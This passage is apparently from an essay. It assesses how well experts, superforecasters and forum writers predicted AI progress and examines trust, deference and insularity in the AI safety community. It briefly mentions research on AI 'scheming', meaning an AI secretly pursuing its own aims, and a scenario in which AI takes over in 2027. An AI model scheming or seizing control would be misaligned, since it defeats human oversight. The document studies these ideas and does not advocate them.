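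The experts were not a typical sample of their professions. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds in four months of discussion.

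By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
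| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every outcome a 50% chance. But these four results were among the biggest surprises in the tournament, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public.

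Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which these assumptions work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

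Experts may have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field and AI happened to advance a lot, rather than because they understood AI better. Experts also expected more than superforecasters did from climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50.

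### Who came closest on AI progress

Published AI researchers have made some of the worst forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

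A smaller group of experts had been less pessimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had to revise its report after EA Forum members objected to how it had presented one question. That question asked panelists to predict other people's judgement, not to give their own opinion. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted that titotal had published the full explanation of the error.

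Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and isn't an AI researcher, had joined the panel himself. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. He also predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel had expected less than 32%, but AI reached 94% by September.

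Todd compares many such forecasts over 18 months and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who read the leaders' six-month predictions as meaning six to 18 months would have done quite well.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September, four were wrong, all because they predicted too much too soon. They came from three company heads, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most credentialed people in the field. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right. It also chooses the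 "loudest" predictions, and cautious forecasts seldom get that much attention.

People with few credentials did well in a survey of forecasts for 2025 analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a set of machine-learning research tasks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. However, predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting three.

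One question allows a closer comparison between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in computer science. After a debate in late 2021, both recorded how likely they thought it was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The conditions of their forecasts differed slightly from the tournament's.

| Forecaster | Chance of a gold medal | Brier score |
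|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | below 8% | above 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | above 16% | below 0.71 |

Yudkowsky, who has no degree, came closest, although he too thought AI would probably fail. He gave the result about twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally on this subject should have moved to odds of about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, or 67%.

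His earlier record is much worse. According to the EA Forum post against deferring to him, around 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans by 2020, and probably by about 2010. He was in his early twenties and has since rejected much of what he wrote then. Still, a reader who credits him for the olympiad should also hold this forecast against him.

### "What 2026 looks like"

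The best-known successful forecast by someone outside academic AI is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research organisation, and later led the team behind *AI 2027*. He wrote the story one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, taking each year as given before imagining the next. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

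| Year in the story | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Companies turn text predictors into chatbots, and excitement about them soars | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage, and interest in chatbots fades | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
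| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Happened in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers focus on letting models work for longer instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do economically valuable work | Right |

Several people have graded the essay. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024, and the yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims, such as "The hype is building", are vague enough that another grader might have graded them differently.

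In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the dates for Diplomacy and the chip controls. Alexander had just co-written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland, another co-author, commented on the outside grader's scores, and the grader then changed several of them. These connections don't make the grades wrong, but none of the graders was a sceptic with a reason to look for failures.

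Kokotajlo reviewed his essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He conceded that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he thought its extent was hard to measure. He had also expected companies to build capable assistants by training language models on games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He believed he had been lucky to get so many of the exact years right. Neither of them mentioned that the essay refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, which Kamala Harris lost.

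By late 2026 the essay looks too cautious about what AI can do. Kokotajlo imagined hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, but he told Collier the number was already in the billions. In his forecast for 2025, AIs mostly produce "plausible-sounding-garbage" when researchers ask them for new ideas, and nothing in his forecast for 2026 suggests that they will soon solve famous mathematical problems. He did correctly expect that AI would not yet have transformed economic growth.

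Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that Kokotajlo's technical claims held up but most of his political and cultural ones did not. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern so far. In its scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the real laboratories still compete with each other. People could predict the technology by expecting steady trends to continue, but there is no comparable trend for predicting how a government will react to it.

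Other forum writers have also underestimated AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) follows up on its author's ten predictions about the limits of AI in 2026. By August one had apparently failed, because an AI model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, roughly as fast as a ten-year-old might.

### Lucky forecasters

People remember "What 2026 looks like", like Gwern's essay on scaling, partly because it turned out well. Suppose 1,000 writers each make five predictions at even odds, and all of them are guessing. The expected number with perfect records is

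1,000 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 31.

Each of the 31 could truthfully claim a perfect record. With enough writers, some will get such a record by chance, without the deception Goldman worried about, in which one person opens sixteen accounts so that one of them looks like a reliable forecaster.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are skilled and are right 80% of the time. About 16 of them will have perfect records, along with about 30 of the 950 guessers. A perfect record raises the chance that a writer is skilled from 5% to 36%, and the writer's next prediction has a 61% chance of being right. After ten correct predictions in a row, the chance that the writer is skilled is 85%.

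Luck is a weaker explanation for Kokotajlo's record than for five correct coin calls, because a guesser would be unlikely to name the size of the largest training run. But his 19 correct claims weren't independent. Much of what he predicted about hype, revenue and new companies followed from his prediction that chatbots would become popular. Nobody seems to have graded the other scenarios written for the same workshop. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021, but this excludes anyone who made fewer predictions and got them right.

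The same problem affects formal competitions. *The copier line* checks whether any of 527 entries on ForecastBench, a test of AI and human forecasters, did better than copying a market's prices. Most did clearly worse. Of the 90 that might have been exactly as good as the market, about two should stand out by chance.

### What would guard against luck

The survey for 2025 avoided most of these problems. Respondents submitted their forecasts by 20 January, and Dean and Lifland (2025) promised in *AI 2025 Forecasts* to resolve all of them at the end of the year. Nobody could quietly withdraw a bad forecast, and the final analysis covered the whole group. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Readers who saw only the best forecaster from one side might have thought that side understood AI better.

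A forum could do this for its own writers by asking everyone who posts about AI timelines to answer the same ten questions each January, under their usual name or pseudonym. It could publish every score, including those of people who later stop posting, along with the forecasts of an AI model and of a simple trend line, which the tournament's participants failed to beat. Several AI models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

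AI could also grade old posts that nobody has had time to check. When the outside grader of Kokotajlo's essay tried this in early 2025, the model's marks differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, which made them nearly useless. The model had no web access, so it couldn't look up what had happened. By August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* was delegating much of the scoring to newer models.

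Public bets require people to agree in advance on an exact event, a date and a judge, and people who overstate their confidence risk losing money. A pseudonymous writer can bet too, if the money goes to a third party beforehand. But settled bets are not a fair sample of anyone's opinions, because people choose what to bet on and need an opponent who disagrees.

Bets on the end of the world have a further difficulty, since a winning pessimist could not collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan therefore paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Someone who thought the world was perfectly safe might accept those terms just to borrow the money, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thinks disaster is.

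### From progress to catastrophe

Forecasting scores can't yet show who is right about catastrophe, and waiting until 2100 may not help much. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave about 2%. If none happens, the experts will have given that outcome an 88% chance and the superforecasters 98%. A reader who began by trusting both groups equally should then trust the superforecasters only slightly more, at 53% to 47%.

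The tournament's organisers tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small social group and often discuss forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well someone predicts actual events.

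The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute suspected that tournament participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested this.

People who predicted AI's progress well may deserve more trust about its dangers, because slow progress was part of the case for low risk. Superforecasters who argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction often doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive soon enough to do so. If they underestimated the speed of progress, they should be more worried. Good forecasters may also worry more about AI. A commenter on the tournament's announcement observed that several forecasters and groups with excellent records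 gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was small and not random.

The tournament allows a rough estimate of how much the speed of progress matters. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI that can cheaply replace human labour exists by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI without that assumption was 0.225%. The experts' figures were 6% and 2%. Agreeing that such AI is coming would reduce the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once it exists, and correct forecasts of test scores do little to settle that.

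The direct evidence also gives little reason to trust people's estimates of long-term risk because they were accurate on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants were close together in skill and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. Their short-range forecasts were much like everyone else's, so results from the next few years could hardly show whether their worry was justified.

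Karger and his co-authors suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That could apply equally to people who are sure there is no risk. Another explanation is that the two sides agree about the next few years but honestly disagree about what follows.

Nardo's distinction also applies to catastrophe, which would depend on how companies, voters and governments respond as well as on the technology. Kokotajlo's record on politics is much weaker than his record on AI. When Collier asked him how far his success in 2021 should make her believe *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He explained that the earlier essay had covered the steps from text predictors to chatbots and agents, while the later one required many more changes, including an explosion in AI's abilities. His answer seems fair. His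 record makes his arguments about catastrophe worth reading, but it is a fairly weak reason to accept them without reading them.

One of his claims about catastrophe can soon be checked. In a later comment on the 2021 essay, he said that his unfinished chapter for 2027 ended with AI taking over, and that he had stopped because the takeover was hard to write. He wanted this on record because many readers who thought advanced AI was decades away had told him the story seemed about right. If 2027 passes without a takeover, he will have been wrong about the date, but that will not refute people who expect one later.

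## Fieldwork, surveys and audits of the AI safety community

Several researchers have studied whom people in AI safety believe, and why, by examining the community's forums, prizes, papers and personal ties. Forecasting scores help readers decide whom they should believe, but don't show whom the community does believe. Many of these researchers already had strong opinions about the community, which could influence their findings more easily than they could influence a Brier score.

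### The Princeton fieldwork

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to accept. The researchers wanted to know how people who think AI is dangerous had formed a community and what keeps it together. They didn't try to establish whether AI is dangerous.

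Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the researchers worked together, lists the four "core sites" they examined: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student goes to the community's forums to read papers on making those models safer. By then the student has heard similar ideas from friends, forum writers and researchers, and could easily mistake them for independent opinions.

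Trust often takes the place of credentials and peer review in this community. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports that Ahmed's team found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and close-knit networks that help a fairly small group gain influence. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that members post research on forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because they consider the problem urgent. A mistake in an early post can therefore spread to several later ones before anyone checks it. She found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", and thought many mainly wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma.

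Fieldwork like this can show that people rely on trust, but not that they rely on it more than other scientists do. Ahmed's team chose not to study other communities in depth, and biologists presumably also pay more attention to colleagues they know. To find out who works on AI safety, the team first looked at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. A search that starts from one funder's grants is likely to find a network of people who share funding.

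Ahmed is also critical of the field. She told Overthink that institutions had quickly fallen for "hype", and called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. AI systems have since done mathematics that makes "hype" a poor description of their abilities, though it doesn't settle how dangerous they are. Her team's paper appeared in a special issue with a similar outlook. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that the power and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. Critics may notice habits that members of the field take for granted, but they also choose which habits to present as problems.

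The community hardly responded to the paper. When a member posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments. One reader had trouble finding the main point, the member explained that someone else had written the paper, and the last comment was about how to format academic texts on the site. None discussed whether the paper's claims about the community were true. The paper evidently got little attention there despite its Princeton affiliation and publication in an academic journal. This could be because the community ignores credentials or because it ignores outsiders.

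### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Prize competitions give outsiders a direct way to challenge funders. Future Fund (2022) offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI, but the fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, another major funder of AI safety, then ran its own contest and awarded $225,000 across six winning essays, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

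Open Philanthropy's contest received 135 submissions. The funder also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the tournament in which superforecasters rated the danger from AI far lower than experts did. Schukraft, answering questions about the contest for Open Philanthropy, wrote that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was. This was expected, because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the funder's views. But the essays had not collectively changed those views "a ton", even among the employees who judged them.

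Paying critics suggests that a funder is at least willing to hear them, but it is unclear why the judges' opinions changed so little. They may have found the essays well made but unconvincing, or they may have been reluctant to abandon beliefs on which they had already spent large sums. A future contest could give some judges an essay with its author's name and others the same essay without it, and record each judge's estimate of the risk before and after reading. If only essays by familiar people changed anyone's estimate, the arguments alone would not explain the changes.

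### Whom forum members defer to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 EA Forum and LessWrong users about AI timelines, which are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own reasoning.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each appeared at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, each appearing at least about twice as often as anyone ranked below them. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

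Credentials don't explain this list very well. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, was in the second group alongside Christiano. Respondents deferred less to surveys of published AI researchers than one commenter on the results had expected. But the five leading people all use their legal names, so the survey doesn't show that a pseudonymous writer could become as influential.

Some of the five most influential people also share assumptions, so Clarke tried grouping three of them (Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky) with "bio anchors" in a single Open Philanthropy cluster. Bio anchors is Cotra's method of estimating how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparing it with the human brain and other biological quantities. Clarke warned against reading much into the cluster's name.

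The grouping matters because of Goldman's point that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word. Suppose ten people each name a year for the arrival of advanced AI, and someone averages their answers. Each original source is typically wrong by ten years, and the sources make their errors independently. If a source supplies a share s of the ten answers, the average is worth

1 / (the sum of s² over all the sources)

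independent opinions. Its typical error is ten years divided by the square root of that number.

| Where the ten people get their dates | Independent opinions | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Each works out a date alone | 10 | 3.2 years |
| Four copy one source, two copy another, four work alone | 4.2 | 4.9 years |
| The same, but the second source copied the first | 2.5 | 6.3 years |
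| All ten copy one source | 1 | 10 years |

If ten people all copy one person's date, and that person later moves it forward by five years, all ten answers will move too, as though each person had found a reason to change their mind. Copying may still be sensible for each of them, because a source that is typically wrong by only three years would do slightly better than the average of ten people working alone.

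The survey probably understates how much people copy each other's dates. One commenter suspected that some of the less popular sources took their dates from the more popular ones. Another pointed out that members admire people who have their own view, so respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they had none. A LessWrong reader admitted being heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, even when the opinion felt like the reader's own. The reader also admitted giving those dates more weight than the methods behind them would have justified on a first reading.

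Anyone could take the survey, so its 91 respondents may not be typical. It also didn't ask how strongly they deferred. A companion post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suggests that people say where their dates come from. One of its model answers is "I honestly don't know who to defer to". If members did this regularly, readers could make the correction in the table themselves.

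### What peer-reviewed papers leave unchecked

Someone who distrusts the forums might turn to research papers instead. Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, looked for signs of careful checking in ten papers on alignment. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about testing models for dangerous behaviour, two about the internal workings of models, and one about robustness. The intervals below show which rates in the wider literature are reasonably compatible with this small sample.

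| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the worst case or under attack | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| A substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. When a sample of n papers contains no examples, the upper end of this type of interval is

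1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 = 27.8%.

If 27.8% of alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would have no paper citing one only about 4% of the time. The practice is therefore unlikely to be common, but it could still occur in one paper in five.

Nearly all the papers discussed their limitations, much as forum authors add an epistemic status note. Both show readers where the author has doubts, but not whether anyone else has checked the work. A paper by credentialed authors can appear at a good conference without any outside team having tested its main claim. No journal had approved the code behind *AI 2027*, but two outside critics examined it within months.

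Navaie's result has some serious weaknesses. He coded all ten papers himself while proposing a code of practice that would require independent verification, so he had a reason to find such verification missing. He also counted only checks that a paper itself cites, but other teams usually replicate a result after the paper appears, too late for it to cite them. nostalgebraist's 2020 post on the logit lens would have failed this test too, although other researchers later examined the method thoroughly. Finally, Navaie didn't code a comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, and those may do no better.

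A second audit, of eight influential papers, shows why someone other than Navaie should do the coding. He writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group of papers, but his table gives the four groups averages of 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means partly present. A second coder scored only three of the eight papers. Navaie describes both audits as preliminary and is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers with an outside coder.

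His proposed remedy would suit writers without credentials well, because a lottery would select important safety claims regardless of who made them. An outside team would have to try to reproduce or break each selected claim, so authors could not choose friendly checkers or steer their strongest claims away from scrutiny. However, his code also asks authors to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and readers can't check those disclosures when the author uses a pseudonym.

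Peer review may also miss the claims that matter most to the public debate. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of them, and almost all the papers rely on automated measurements. The catastrophic risks the field discusses in public are almost absent. Reviewers have therefore judged many experiments on existing models, but seldom the argument that future models could kill everyone, which people mostly make on forums and in books. A researcher who has published ten interpretability papers has shown skill in that area, but referees may never have examined their views on extinction.

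*Whose Safety?* set out to criticise the field for neglecting harm to Black communities, and its authors had predicted that safety papers would seldom study people or institutions. About 1% of the papers studied people. The counts depend on which papers they classed as safety rather than ethics, but a modest change in that boundary would hardly make the share large.

### Who works with whom

Credentialed researchers also write mostly with people in their own camp. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authors at twelve conferences to compare AI safety with AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as biased hiring software. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers, then linked people who had written together. In 83.1% of the links, both people belonged to the same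 camp.

Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed" because their work used vocabulary from both fields. About half the regular authors therefore had some contact with both subjects, which suggests that the two communities were not isolated from each other.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration evidently arises because a few people write with many others, whatever their subject. The distance between the fields is better evidence of a split, since 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

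The study covers only conference papers, so it provides no direct evidence about Gwern or titotal. It also measures only co-authorship, and people may read and learn from researchers they never write with. Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics together, and they recommend more shared venues. A large gap between the two fields supports that recommendation, although they also published the shuffled results that make the gap look smaller.

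In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a much broader field. They searched two academic databases up to 1 November 2023, followed references from influential papers, and ended with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data that make a system less accurate. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety and shouldn't be treated as a project about extinction alone.

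"AI Safety for Everyone", a review of 383 papers, acknowledges that it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it calls central platforms for certain communities. It found many engineers because it searched academic databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Ahmed's team started with the grants of an effective altruist billionaire, which led it to many effective altruists. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither shows what share of the field it covers. A reader would learn almost nothing from the 383 papers about how pseudonymous writers fare, because the search excluded the places where those writers publish.

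### The debate about insularity

Reporters have found personal ties that databases don't record. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to deal with people he already knew. When a stranger applies, he first has to find out who they are. Favoring acquaintances is a reasonable way to save time, but it puts talented people with no friends in the field at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage is probably larger for someone who applies under a new pseudonym.

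Funding, jobs and friendships also connect people in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. METR, whose measurements underlie several forecasts of AI progress, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from the leading AI companies. Many researchers in the San Francisco area also have friends or partners who work at those companies. Transformer reports that people generally seem to handle such ties in good faith, but a critic who depends on the same funders and friends has more to lose by speaking up.

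Shared hopes and fears can also affect how people interpret experiments. In a 2025 paper, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They warn that researchers who worry about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, especially since a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar complaint about research priorities, attributing the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

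Defenders of close networks point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. The members of a small group that worked almost alone for a decade were also bound to know each other. Formal institutions don't guarantee neutral judgement either. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

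Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the field the article criticizes. That might have made its reporters gentler, so their criticism is more credible than the same criticism from a rival would be. It also means that even the field's critics in the press may get money from the same funder.

Some insiders agree with the criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the community had made. Their answers included insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. The interviewer asked them for their own opinions, but some may still have repeated complaints they had heard at the same events. Some important organisations were missing from the interviews, and those who took part may have been unusually willing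 to criticise.

### Open argument or insider status

These findings could mean that the community replaced credentials with open argument. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, became one of its most trusted forecasters, a funder paid people to disagree with it, and forum members named their own reasoning as often as almost anything else. The findings could also mean that insider status took the place of credentials, so that members give most of their attention, jobs and money to people they already know and overrate those people's arguments.

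Each reading could be right about a different stage of a career. An unknown writer may need an excellent argument to get noticed, then find that readers accept weaker ones once they know the name. Yudkowsky's history and the extra voting power that comes with karma fit this explanation about as well as they fit the first reading.

Repeating the 2022 survey would help show whether members defer to forecasters because of their arguments and evidence or because of their status. In 2022, members associated Cotra with dates around 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo with five to seven years, and progress since then has been closer to what Kokotajlo expected. If members respond to evidence, they should now defer to him more. But he was already well known in 2022, so greater deference to him could also reflect status. Little-known forecasters with records as good as his would provide a better test. If members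 have begun to rely on them too, argument and evidence probably explain the deference, but if hardly anyone has heard of them, status probably matters more.

A research group could run another test when hiring by having outsiders grade applicants' work without names, then letting its staff choose in the usual way. If the staff's acquaintances receive offers with lower grades than strangers need, the group is favoring people its staff know. The staff may object that they know useful things about their acquaintances that the work doesn't show, such as whether they finish projects. The group could check this by comparing how the acquaintances and strangers it hired had performed after a year.

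The most relevant test for writers such as titotal would be whether authors correct the errors these writers point out. Researchers could collect every factual error that readers reported on a forum in one year, and have someone who can't see the reporters' names judge which reports were right. They could then compare how often authors corrected their posts when the report came from a well-known member, a new pseudonym or an academic outsider. The *AI 2027* forecasters did make corrections, but one famous case doesn't show how authors usually respond.

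Tests like these would still depend on who designs them. A critic of the community might count a polite refusal as evidence of a closed mind, while a member might call it sound judgement about a bad argument. The two could design the study together and agree in advance which results would count against each view. Navaie registered his method before completing his study, which makes it harder for him to change the rules after seeing the results. But he chose the rules alone, and one of them counts a paper as unverified if the verification came later.

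## How outside writers reached governments

A forum post's score and replies show how members received it, but governments publish no comparable record of what officials read. People therefore often infer a writer's influence from a single remark, or from a policy that happens to resemble an essay. These kinds of evidence differ a lot in strength.

### Four levels of evidence

A simple scale makes the cases easier to compare:

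1. Seen: an official read the text or heard part of it.
2. Repeated: an official named the text or made its argument in public.
3. Cited: a government report, a bill or another official document refers to the text.
4. Acted on: officials made a decision, and the record gives the text as a reason.

The levels describe the public evidence, and private influence may be greater. An official can skip a level, for example by repeating an argument from a briefing without reading the original essay. A speech counts as repetition even when a parliament prints it, because only the speaker is responsible for the words.

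A resemblance between a politician's warning and a writer's argument doesn't by itself show that the writer influenced the politician. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the House of Representatives, warned a hearing about AI that escapes human control. He illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix*, a film older than any of the forums (U.S. Congress, 2025). Someone who heard only the warning might have attributed it to Yudkowsky's influence.

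Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that officials did or didn't use a certain essay. If the policy had a 60% chance of passing without the essay and a 70% chance with it, the fact that it passed raises the probability that officials used the essay from 50% to only 54%.

### A magazine article at a White House briefing

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. *Time* magazine published his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to enforce the ban even if that meant bombing a data centre. Yudkowsky has no degree, but *Time* gave readers a reason to listen to him by introducing him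 as someone "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

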